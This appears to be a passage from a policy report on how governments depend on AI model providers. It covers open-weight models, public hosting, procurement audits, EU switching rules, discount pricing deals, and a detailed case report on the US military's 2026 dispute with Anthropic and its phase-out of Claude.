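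Shevlane still considers this difficult, because a developer has little control over software on someone else's computer and cannot watch how people use it. The protections also restrict honest customers. A benefits office could not easily fine-tune such a model on its own claims, and an expiring key would again let the developer cut the office off. Without such a key, the developer cannot recall a model that proves dangerous.

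### Open weights and the provider's veto

The same irrevocability can also benefit customers. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that a government with its own copy of the weights can use a model on its own terms, because no provider can withdraw it. Grogan would object to a closed model even if the provider's current rules were acceptable, since the provider could later change them or end the service. An electric utility may not cut off a defence contractor because it disapproves of what the contractor makes, and Grogan thinks AI suppliers should not be able to cut off the military for such reasons either.

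A government that has a model's weights can run the model on computers cut off from outside networks and train it further on secret data. In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can use this way without any relationship with the company.

Open models remain some months behind the frontier, though Grogan claims they have caught up, which would make the choice easy. The gap may not matter to a benefits office, but it could matter to a military. With an open-weight model, no company could refuse a particular use, which would also remove a restraint on the government. Goodwin and Salem find it worrying that a company's refusal, rather than a law, kept the Pentagon from using Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

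According to Open Future's *Open Source, AI and the Paradox of Open*, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah West argue that a handful of corporations control the scarce and expensive computing power needed to build AI models and use them at scale. Preparing the training data is another bottleneck. A ministry that downloads free weights may therefore have to rent computers from one of the large technology companies it hoped to avoid.

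Grogan largely concedes the point about computing. He says cloud companies are harder for customers to leave than model companies, because moving huge stores of data is slow and expensive, customers build cloud services into everything from storage to identity checks, and security approvals take years. By comparison, he says, a customer can replace a model's API in an afternoon. That may be true of the connection itself, but testing a new model's answers on disability claims would take much longer.

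Widder and colleagues are concerned with who dominates the industry, and Grogan with whether a provider can take a model away from a customer, so both can be right. A cloud company can switch off a ministry's rented computers, but the ministry can run the same weights elsewhere if it has kept a copy and can find the computing capacity. Foster adds that even partly open models help outsiders cut costs, build skills and perhaps catch up with the leading firms. He expects companies to keep releasing them because they are competing for technological leadership.

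That expectation matters because having a model's current weights gives an institution no right to future versions. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that Llama 4 will be Meta's last open-weight model as the company turns to closed ones. The paper also criticises Llama's licence, which contains restrictions and lets Meta revoke it. An institution that depends on regular improvements remains exposed to such decisions, though its existing model will keep working.

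### Public models and public hosting

Tan and colleagues conclude that open models need support from public institutions. Someone with an ordinary computer can use and improve most open-source software, but a large AI model needs expensive machines even to run. Tan and colleagues compare this to a library where the books are free, but there are so many that only people who can pay a private guide can find the one they want.

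Under one proposal, public money would fund the whole life of a model, including the computers that run it and the further training that makes it useful. Governments, universities, national laboratories and nonprofits would host and maintain the models and answer to the public for them. Private companies could still take part if they committed to openness, safety and community control.

Public money already supports AI, though much of it goes to private companies. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* (2026) compares this support with earlier subsidies for oil and coal. It also points out that a tool built inside government can still depend on a company. Consult, the British government's software for sorting responses to public consultations, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Tan and colleagues want governments to redirect existing public spending on AI, so their proposal does not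 necessarily need a new budget.

Cost is the most obvious difficulty. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, shares the worry about closed laboratories but puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. Grogan cites a much lower figure, the reported training cost of under $6 million for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025. A public programme should not budget on that figure, because it covers only the training of a single earlier model rather than the full cost of a new frontier one.

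Quality is also a problem. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions, has access to more than 10 million hours of processor time on public supercomputers, but Tan and colleagues describe the quality of its models so far as unremarkable beside leading open-weight families such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Earlier European projects each built models for particular languages, which divided public computing among so many projects that none had enough to train a frontier model. Users have noticed the difference in quality. In January 2026, a small Llama model had about 6 million monthly downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, while a comparable model from the nonprofit OLMo project had 170,000.

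Many public technology projects have also been slow and badly managed. Tan and colleagues respond by citing successes such as GPS and the Hubble Space Telescope, and the European physics laboratory CERN as an example of countries pooling their resources. Their best evidence from AI is LAION, a nonprofit that trained models on public supercomputers. Its audio model CLAP had 14 million monthly downloads in January 2026. But CLAP links sounds to text and is much more specialised than a frontier language model, so its success does not show that a public body could match Claude or GPT.

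The case for public hosting is stronger than the case for public training. A national computing centre could run an open-weight model that a company had already paid to train, for a fraction of what training one would cost, and several agencies could share it. The agencies would still rely on companies to release better weights. Public ownership would not guarantee accountability either. Houston's school district, a public body, kept using scores it had never checked.

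### Questions that evidence can answer

Some of these disagreements are about values and cannot be resolved with evidence. They include how much risk of misuse a country should accept so that its agencies can control their own models, and whether a company should be able to refuse a lawful order. Other disagreements are about facts. Outsiders cannot easily study how much misuse providers' monitoring prevents, because the providers hold most of the records. The following questions are easier to investigate.

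| Question | Why it matters | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| What terms do public bodies accept when they buy AI? | If laws and published rules already set the main limits, the concern about procurement weakens | Audits, contracts and public registers |
| Can a provider or government cut off a public user, and how quickly can the user recover? | Holding the weights is worth more if cut-offs happen and replacement is slow | The Pentagon dispute and the June 2026 export order |
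| How often do hosted models change or disappear? | Frequent unannounced changes would weaken the case for leaving control with providers | Repeated measurements of live services |
| What can outsiders learn about a model without its weights? | If an API is enough for good scrutiny, controlled access and accountability are easier to combine | Tests that compare levels of access |
| Do open-weight models do public work well enough? | A right to keep a model is of little use if the model does the job badly | Hospital studies and controlled comparisons |
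| Can institutions afford to run models and keep them working? | Both self-hosting and public hosting depend on it | Experience of institutions that have tried |

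## Audits and disclosures: what public bodies use and on what terms

A public body's contract for a rented AI model determines most of the body's rights over that model, and few outsiders read the contract. Auditors can demand to see it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, did so for *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), its audit of how federal agencies buy AI.

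### How the auditors chose their cases

GAO reviewed 13 AI purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. It analysed 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials who worked on them. It also interviewed officials at a fifth agency, the Department of Commerce, mainly about government-wide initiatives. GAO chose the 13 purchases for their variety, so its results do not generalise to the rest of the government.

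Only four of the 13 use generative AI, which can write a summary or a letter. The others perform tasks such as matching travellers' faces at airports or looking for seizures in patients' recordings. The audit is therefore better evidence about how agencies buy AI in general than about their reliance on frontier models.

Finding the purchases took GAO some work. It started from the inventories of AI uses that civilian agencies publish, then asked officials whether each entry it was considering involved a contract. Officials also suggested one recent purchase that was missing from the public inventory. For the Defense Department, GAO used a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. A journalist or a citizens' group would have had the public inventories, but not the officials' help or the classified list.

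### Rights missing from the contract

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of Homeland Security, bought a tool that identified damaged buildings in aerial photographs after a disaster. State officials and other federal agencies could have used the results in their own recovery work, but FEMA could not share them because it had not obtained the necessary data rights when it awarded the contract.

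FEMA's other tool used generative AI to help draft plans for reducing a community's risk from future disasters. Officials did not have time to negotiate a new contract, so they placed an order under an existing one. This limited the AI terms they could add, and they could not require the vendor to test the system after the award in order to improve it. FEMA could presumably still check the drafts, but it could not use the contract to make the vendor look for the causes of any errors.

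In both cases, the agency had signed away the rights it needed, or never secured them, before anyone used the tool. Neither case involved a frontier company refusing a request. In economic theory, the hold-up problem arises from events that the parties to a contract could not have foreseen, but FEMA could have foreseen that states would want maps of damaged buildings.

Maven, a military programme that uses AI to find potential targets in imagery, began with similar gaps. The Defense Department funded it without well-defined requirements to get new capabilities quickly, and officials later found they could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables. They wrote more exact requirements and data rights into later contracts. An agency can fix a bad first contract this way if it has enough bargaining power when it negotiates the next one.

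Sometimes an agency acquires AI without asking for it. GSA bought software to track building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot. GAO notes that agencies get upgrades faster when vendors take the lead, but their contracts may then lack AI terms, which exposes them to unexpected costs or a model that becomes less reliable over time. Goodwin and Salem's worry that AI spreads through government without a public decision fits this case quite well, though a maintenance chatbot has little power over anyone.

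### Expertise, testing and price

GAO grouped the difficulties officials described into six areas, including expertise, data rights, testing and pricing. Officials at all five agencies recognised all six. GAO had first selected problems that most of the agencies raised and then checked them with the rest, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, and the individual accounts are more informative.

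The Department of Veterans Affairs uses a system called Automated Decision Support to help assess veterans' benefit claims. Department officials had too little technical expertise to set good criteria for choosing between vendors. They also found the department's standard security terms inadequate for protecting veterans' information and had to develop stronger ones.

Testing AI services is difficult even for specialists. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that no well-defined, universal tests exist because the services vary so much. GSA's USAi platform gives agencies access to several companies' models, and GSA runs the same tests on leading models over time. GSA officials said they needed the results to decide whether new versions justified their often much higher prices. A record of these results would also help agencies notice when a model has changed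 and compare a replacement with the model they already use.

The Army received a proposal to license targeting software for its new XM-30 combat vehicles at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet, on top of the cost of the vehicles. The Army rejected the proposal and is looking for cheaper licences. It could do so easily because it had not yet built its fleet around the software. Officials on another Army project said buyers often consider the cost of training a model but forget the cost of the computers needed to run it for years afterwards.

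None of the four agencies that made the 13 purchases systematically recorded lessons from them that other agencies could use, and none of their policies required it. FEMA staff found that the damage-mapping model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record for colleagues who might use the same contract elsewhere. Veterans Affairs dropped a tool that searched survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts because it decided the tool did not improve enough on existing methods to justify its cost. It documented no lessons from this, although it had several other AI projects on suicide prevention.

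GAO recommended that the four agencies collect such lessons and send them to a shared repository, and all of them agreed. Until they do, each new buyer negotiates with companies that have negotiated far more contracts than it has.

Homeland Security officials said FEMA had also retired both of its tools by February 2026. At least three of the 13 projects have therefore ended, which shows that agencies do not keep every AI system they buy. These cases provide little evidence about how hard it is to change providers, because the suicide-prevention tool never entered full use and the audit does not state why FEMA retired its tools, what replaced them or what the changes cost.

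### Exit terms in the United States

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued a memorandum, M-25-22, that tells agencies how to buy AI. Several of its instructions concern what happens when an agency wants to leave. As GAO summarises them, agencies should:

- write calls for bids that encourage vendors to offer knowledge transfer, portable data and models, clear licences and transparent prices;
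- include terms on vendor lock-in, government data and intellectual property in the contract itself;
- work with the vendor to carry out the terms on rights and data once they decide not to extend a contract.

Knowledge transfer means the vendor passes on what the agency's staff or the next contractor would need to run the service. Data portability lets the agency take its files, prompts and logs to another supplier in a usable form. Model portability is harder to achieve because the provider of a closed model is unlikely to give its weights to a departing customer. The agency could instead ask for its training examples and test results.

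The memorandum gave agencies until 29 December 2025 to bring their policies into line with it. GAO's audit cannot show whether the exit terms work. The newest contract it analysed dates from February 2025, two months before the memorandum, and it reviewed departmental policies as they stood in September 2025, before the deadline. GAO does give reason for caution, as it found that Veterans Affairs had not fully carried out earlier purchasing guidance from the budget office and so missed chances to save billions of dollars.

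Other contract terms could narrow an agency's choices. GSA has been drafting a standard clause for AI contracts. In August 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to the clause, partly because it might exclude open-source AI. If the final clause does exclude it, agencies would lose the option that gives them the most control over a model, regardless of the memorandum's provisions on portability.

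### The European Union's switching rules

The EU went further and gave customers a legal right to switch providers. The switching rules in its Data Act have applied since 12 September 2025 to "data processing services", which include cloud computing and software delivered over the internet. The definition probably also covers hosted AI models, although the drafters had cloud customers in mind.

Under the Act, a provider may require no more than two months' notice before a customer starts a switch. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete it, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer then has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. Until 12 January 2027, a provider may charge no more than its own costs for the switch. After that, it may charge nothing, even for transferring the data out. In November 2025 the European Commission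 proposed lighter duties for some custom-made services and smaller providers under older contracts.

These rules would reduce only some of a European benefits office's switching costs. The office could export the text it had sent and the summaries it had received. It might not be able to take a fine-tuned version of a closed model, because the Act protects the provider's trade secrets and intellectual property. Providers of basic computing infrastructure must help a departing customer get comparable results from the new service. Providers of other services mostly have to offer open interfaces and export data in a common format.

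A ban on switching fees would not reduce the $500,000 that the agency in the earlier example spent on rewriting and retesting prompts, out of a total switching cost of $1.2 million. The Act also allows penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, so an office with a three-year contract may still have to pay to leave.

### What happened when the $1 deals ended

In August 2025 GSA announced agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google under the OneGov purchasing programme. ChatGPT Enterprise cost $1 per agency, Anthropic also charged $1, and Google charged 47 cents per agency for Gemini. These prices were unrelated to the cost of serving a large department and resemble the first-period discount in Farrell and Klemperer's model.

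The first deals were due to end in September 2026, which makes their renewal a rough test of the theory.

| Provider | Initial price | Price at the start of December 2026 | Current offer ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50% off the price of tokens | December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 | 40% off the price of tokens | January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency, after two extensions | February 2027 |

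The OpenAI agreement came first. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reported that agencies would pay half price for the text they process, with no access fee or minimum spend. OpenAI also waived a monthly licence fee of $15 per user. Anthropic extended its $1 offer by a month and then adopted the same kind of pricing, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). Google has so far put off the decision. Its deal expired on 15 November but now runs until 28 February 2027, according to *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026).

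Suppose a department's use would cost $1 million a year at list price. It paid OpenAI $1 in the first year and would pay $500,000 in the next. With Anthropic it would pay $600,000. The theory of introductory pricing predicts a price increase, and this one is so large because the starting price was almost zero.

The increase does not prove that OpenAI or Anthropic is exploiting customers who cannot leave. A price close to zero could not last anyway, and the new prices are below what other customers pay. Private-sector companies have also moved from per-user to usage-based pricing, so the change is not specific to government. Judging whether the new price includes a premium for lock-in would require knowing what it costs the provider to serve an agency and what a rival would charge for the same work.

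GAO reports that GSA chose usage-based pricing for its own USAi platform because it expected most employees to use the service only lightly. An agency with many occasional users may pay less this way than it would for individual licences, but its bill is harder to predict. According to FedScoop, the research firm Gartner says vendors do not make clear how they count and bill tokens, and an analyst at Forrester, another research firm, warns that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost. An agency with a percentage discount also pays more if the list price rises. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a blog post that compares GSA's documents, notes that the agreement includes some "most-favored pricing" protection.

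The new contracts are easier to leave in one respect, because they set no minimum purchase. An agency can cut its use of ChatGPT to nothing and stop paying. If anything keeps it there, it is the work of switching and the habits of its staff. In an August 2026 headline, FedScoop warned of "behavioral dependency" among the millions of federal employees who had been using the tools.

An agency's decision to stay with OpenAI or Anthropic despite Google's 47-cent offer is weak evidence of lock-in or of a real preference for the other product, because an agency that moved in early December could count on the low price for less than three months. The agency in the earlier example, with 10,000 staff and a switching cost of $1.2 million, would need to save at least $40 per person per month to recover that cost in three months. It might sensibly stay where it was even if it considered Gemini just as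 good. A decision to stay would be much better evidence if Google had fixed its price until 2028.

Less data is available on use than on price. OpenAI said in September that more than a million government employees had access to ChatGPT under the existing agreements, and Will reports OpenAI's estimate that the new deal extends access to about 23 million people across all levels of government. Both figures measure access rather than use, so neither shows whether staff wrote fewer prompts once their agency had to pay for each one. Bot Mutiny lists two terms that could eventually provide an answer: OpenAI must give GSA data on use and savings, and the two sides will review progress after a year.

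GSA says its AI offers have saved the government $1.4 billion. That figure probably overstates the saving, because few departments would otherwise have bought three AI assistants for their whole workforce at list price. It could also be read as a rough measure of what the companies' free year was worth on paper, which is a concern for anyone who expects them to try to recover that amount later.

### One department says it has no alternative

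The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025, after Anthropic's $1 offer. When the offer was about to end, HHS published a notice that it planned to buy Claude without an open competition. According to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026), the department argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting, summarising and data analysis. HHS described the purchase as a limited award to keep the service running until the department could hold a competition among several companies.

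Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who described "regulation by contract", told FedScoop that the notice appeared to be an admission of dependence. She said that HHS was describing fairly general chatbot services and that the difficulty of switching suppliers is not normally a reason to avoid competition.

Her reading is persuasive, because HHS had other suppliers. It had introduced ChatGPT a couple of months before Claude, according to FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide*. It had also stopped using Claude for a time, shutting its employees out early in 2026 after President Trump moved against Anthropic. An employee of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is part of HHS, said the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts", according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*. The FDA began moving its own chatbot, Elsa, from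 Claude to Google's Gemini.

HHS could evidently carry on without Claude, but some of its staff expected to lose a great deal of work, and by October it was telling potential competitors in a legal notice that no other product would meet its needs. This looks more like lock-in than dependence. The notice is imperfect evidence, though, because HHS had to claim that only one company could do the job to skip the competition. The planned competition should provide better evidence, particularly if HHS publishes what it would cost to move from Claude to the winning bid.

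### Britain's incomplete records

Most British evidence comes from questions that officials had to answer. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government's work, disclosed in reply to a freedom-of-information request that ten of its eleven AI tools relied on models from US companies. It withheld its plans for keeping the tools running if a model became unavailable.

The count shows where the models come from, but not how many of the ten tools an American company could switch off. Anyone assessing the Cabinet Office's exposure would need to know which tools use closed models and which run open-weight models on the government's own computers, and how many staff or decisions rely on each tool.

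The continuity plans would show more clearly than the list of suppliers how hard it would be to leave one. A good plan would include a replacement model, an estimate of how long the change would take and the date it was last tried. The government may have sound reasons not to publish these details, since they could help an attacker. An auditor or a parliamentary committee could still ask to see the plans in private and report whether they exist and have been tested.

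No one can repeat the Cabinet Office count for the whole government from existing records. A minister has told Parliament that there is no central record of which AI models departments use. The government plans a repository, which would be most useful if it listed the model and host behind each tool and if departments updated it when either changed. Ministers could then find out within hours which services a withdrawn model would affect, instead of having to ask every department.

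*UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reported that the Ministry of Defence leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. Even a complete list of the ministry's software would not show which policies staff had used AI to help write.

Spending records give a broader view, but they cover cloud computing rather than AI models. The Next Web (2026) cites a Computer Weekly analysis that found 95% of central and local public bodies spent money on the largest cloud companies' services in 2023/24. The share was 99% of more than 1,100 organisations when the analysis included software that runs on those companies' computers. The big cloud companies or their resellers received £9.9 billion of the £17.7 billion that went to major technology suppliers. Britain's competition regulator found that Amazon and Microsoft have entrenched market power in cloud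 services, but chose voluntary commitments over binding rules.

Members of Parliament have begun to treat reliance on American technology as a strategic risk. According to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*, a committee warned in its July 2026 report *Science Diplomacy* that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technologies. Spending data cannot show how quickly a department could switch suppliers if an ally cut it off.

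## Case report: the US military's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, set out to remove Anthropic's Claude from its systems. Removing it took about seven months. The two sides had disagreed over whether the military could use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic sued, so emails and memos that would normally have stayed private became public.

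The most detailed account is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August. Most of the facts in it were undisputed.

### Claude on classified networks

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Department of Defense began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), said that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company on the government's classified networks and listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses.

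The military's arrangement differed from the ordinary API that a benefits office might use. Once Anthropic had given a model to the department or a contractor, the company could not see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The deployed copy stayed the same until a new version replaced it. Cloud companies and the department tested each new version before anyone could use it in operations.

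Anthropic could therefore limit the military's use of Claude only by contract, and it could not directly check whether the department complied. Anthropic's military terms were looser than its commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

### The case for each side

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, another of the department's platforms. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put the phrase "any lawful use" into all the department's AI contracts.

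The department's best argument rests on democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary and cut the budget, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, as saying that military rules could not be "in the hands of one private company". The Pentagon objected to a supplier having the final say even though, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, it has said it does not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose.

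Michael also raised a practical worry, saying Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for a think tank that backed the department, argues that commanders face uncertainty when the vendor of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses. A civilian agency had already run into a supplier's limits in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access.

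Amodei agreed that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions. He argued that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and he had offered to work with the department to make them more reliable. He also argued that surveillance law has not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and an AI system can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to stay within the law would not prevent this if it is already legal.

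Both arguments can be right. A government may insist on deciding how it uses its tools, and a company may decline to sell a tool for some purposes. Usually the two then stop doing business, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The court cases arose because the government went further than ending the contract.

### The order of 27 February

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of the model. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei called the threats contradictory because the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential. He refused the demand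 on 26 February.

On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Defense Department and similar users six months to do so. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

Michael set out the department's reasons afterwards, in a four-page memo on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal decision the next day. Anthropic received its letter on 4 March, the same morning that Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here". On 5 March the department's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

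Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation. Press reports in the court record link that operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Before the order, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

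### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. Lin's court in California heard the case about the older law. Congress had assigned challenges under the newer one to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence purchasing power dating from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
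| Risk covered | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Court's view of the motive | Retaliation for public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld by two judges to one |

Lin accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked. She objected to the penalties and found that the department would not have imposed them without Anthropic's public criticism. Her evidence included Hegseth's post about the company's "arrogance" and Michael's complaint about its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

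The courts also drew different conclusions from the way Claude works. Lin relied on unrebutted evidence that Anthropic could not access a model once it was deployed. The D.C. Circuit majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that, as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion, the department cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". The two points are compatible, because Anthropic had no power over the copy already in use, but the military would eventually want a better one and would have to rely on Anthropic to make it.

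The majority's reading of the 2018 law is more worrying for other suppliers because it requires no bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking the same label. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

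### The softening outside the military

On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures, including the president's order to civilian agencies. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges did not want to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict". MeriTalk reported that from then on Anthropic could not work on defence contracts but could work with other agencies.

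The government soon wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, which is especially useful for cybersecurity. Anthropic announced it on 7 April, and Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials ten days later. According to news reports in the court record, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it. Lin asked why the government would work this way with a company it believed might sabotage it, and the government offered no evidence to explain this.

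In early September Michael said that the department's supply chain label still applied, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. But by autumn, the Department of Health and Human Services was planning to buy Claude without competitive bidding, and civilian agencies had a new discount agreement with Anthropic.

At the start of December 2026, Anthropic was therefore still shut out of defence work but could do business with the rest of the government. As of 20 November, the full D.C. Circuit had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

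### Seven months to stop using Claude

The department had planned to finish phasing out Claude by the end of August. It stopped using Claude in early October, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean article based on a BBC report of 5 October. The article attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude and puts it at about two months, though the dates suggest closer to five weeks. The phase-out lasted 220 days, counting from the president's order to the BBC report.

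Civilian agencies were much faster. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform on the day of the order, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately. The Treasury removed it by the end of the following week. These agencies mostly had to switch off a service that staff used directly, whereas the military had built Claude into other systems. The difference fits the theory that switching costs depend heavily on integration, although blocking a chatbot takes less effort than replacing the work it did. After announcing that it would disable Claude, the health department was still asking employees on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

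The 220 days measure only how long the switch took. Nobody has published how many staff hours the department spent, what it paid the new suppliers or how much work it had to redo. Some of the time may have been spent waiting, for example for security reviews. Anthropic had needed 18 months of vetting to get its top-secret clearance. The department was also fighting a war, so it had reason to keep a working tool for as long as it could.

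An end date does not show that the replacements were as good as Claude, or even that every system had moved. Toh and Mullins cite a Reuters report from March in which military users said dropping Claude was not easy. Three weeks after the BBC report, they still thought it "far from clear" that the military had weaned itself off Anthropic's technology.

The department was exposed to hold-up because it needed time to replace Claude, but Anthropic did not exploit this. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) offered the models at nominal cost, with engineering support, for as long as the transition took. He may have hoped to win the customer back, and Trump had threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful. Whatever the motive, the price during the phase-out does not measure how much the department would have paid to keep Claude.

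Few customers could have put Anthropic under such pressure, and a hospital or city council that disagreed with its terms could not. The company told the court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. The case shows that one exceptionally powerful buyer could leave a frontier company in about seven months, at unknown cost, but not how long an ordinary public body would need. One with shallow integration might need only a few days.

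### Claude inside other companies' products

The department got much of its access to Claude through other companies. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the data analytics company Palantir runs for the military. It collects data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web, and helps commanders choose targets. Claude sorted and analysed information in the system. Although public money paid for Maven's development, Toh and Mullins point out that Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military.

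A department can change the model inside Maven and still depend on Palantir. Google was the main industry partner on Project Maven, the programme behind the system, until it withdrew in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested. Palantir took over its contract. The military had therefore already lost one supplier over ethical objections, and it responded by relying on another. Toh and Mullins think the government should build and maintain more of its own data systems, even though this would cost more at first.

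Agency staff could also be relying on Claude through Microsoft's Copilot or Amazon's Bedrock, even if their agency has no contract with Anthropic. Enforcing a ban then requires finding every such use, including those in products that subcontractors supply.

The scope of the ban was also unclear. Hegseth's post covered all commercial activity between military contractors and Anthropic. Amodei read the formal letter as covering only Claude's use as a direct part of defence contracts, so a contractor could still use it for other customers. Lin held that the wider boycott went beyond the secretary's legal authority. Trade associations told her court that companies had meanwhile had contracts terminated and had to re-engineer products they sold to the government. The associations represent contractors with money at stake, but their account is consistent with the confusion in the instructions.

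Goodwin and Salem add that developers use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write ordinary software. Nobody can reliably identify that software as AI-generated, so a contractor could not certify that none of its products contained code written by Claude. This would make a strict ban almost impossible to enforce. This problem matters much less for dependence, because the finished software runs without Claude and Anthropic cannot switch it off.

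### The replacements

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that by June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that in September officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, and that they described early deployments of frontier models tuned for the military. The military has since used OpenAI's tools in particular more.

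Less is known about the terms. Toh and Mullins say only that the new deals, including one with Google for classified work, "appear to" give the department more control over how it uses the models. If OpenAI's "safety stack" also covers classified work, the department has replaced a supplier that could not see its prompts with one that can watch for forbidden uses. The department may therefore have less freedom in practice, even if its contract gives it more. Outsiders cannot judge this properly without the full agreements and an account of how the monitoring works on classified systems.

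The department now has several suppliers to fall back on, but no published test shows that it can switch between them quickly.

### What Congress, the courts and the public could see

Anthropic's two prohibitions limited what the US government could do to its own citizens and in war. The company wrote them into a contract, and the department then removed them by changing suppliers. Congress voted on neither step, which is the pattern Goodwin and Salem fear when procurement replaces public rulemaking.

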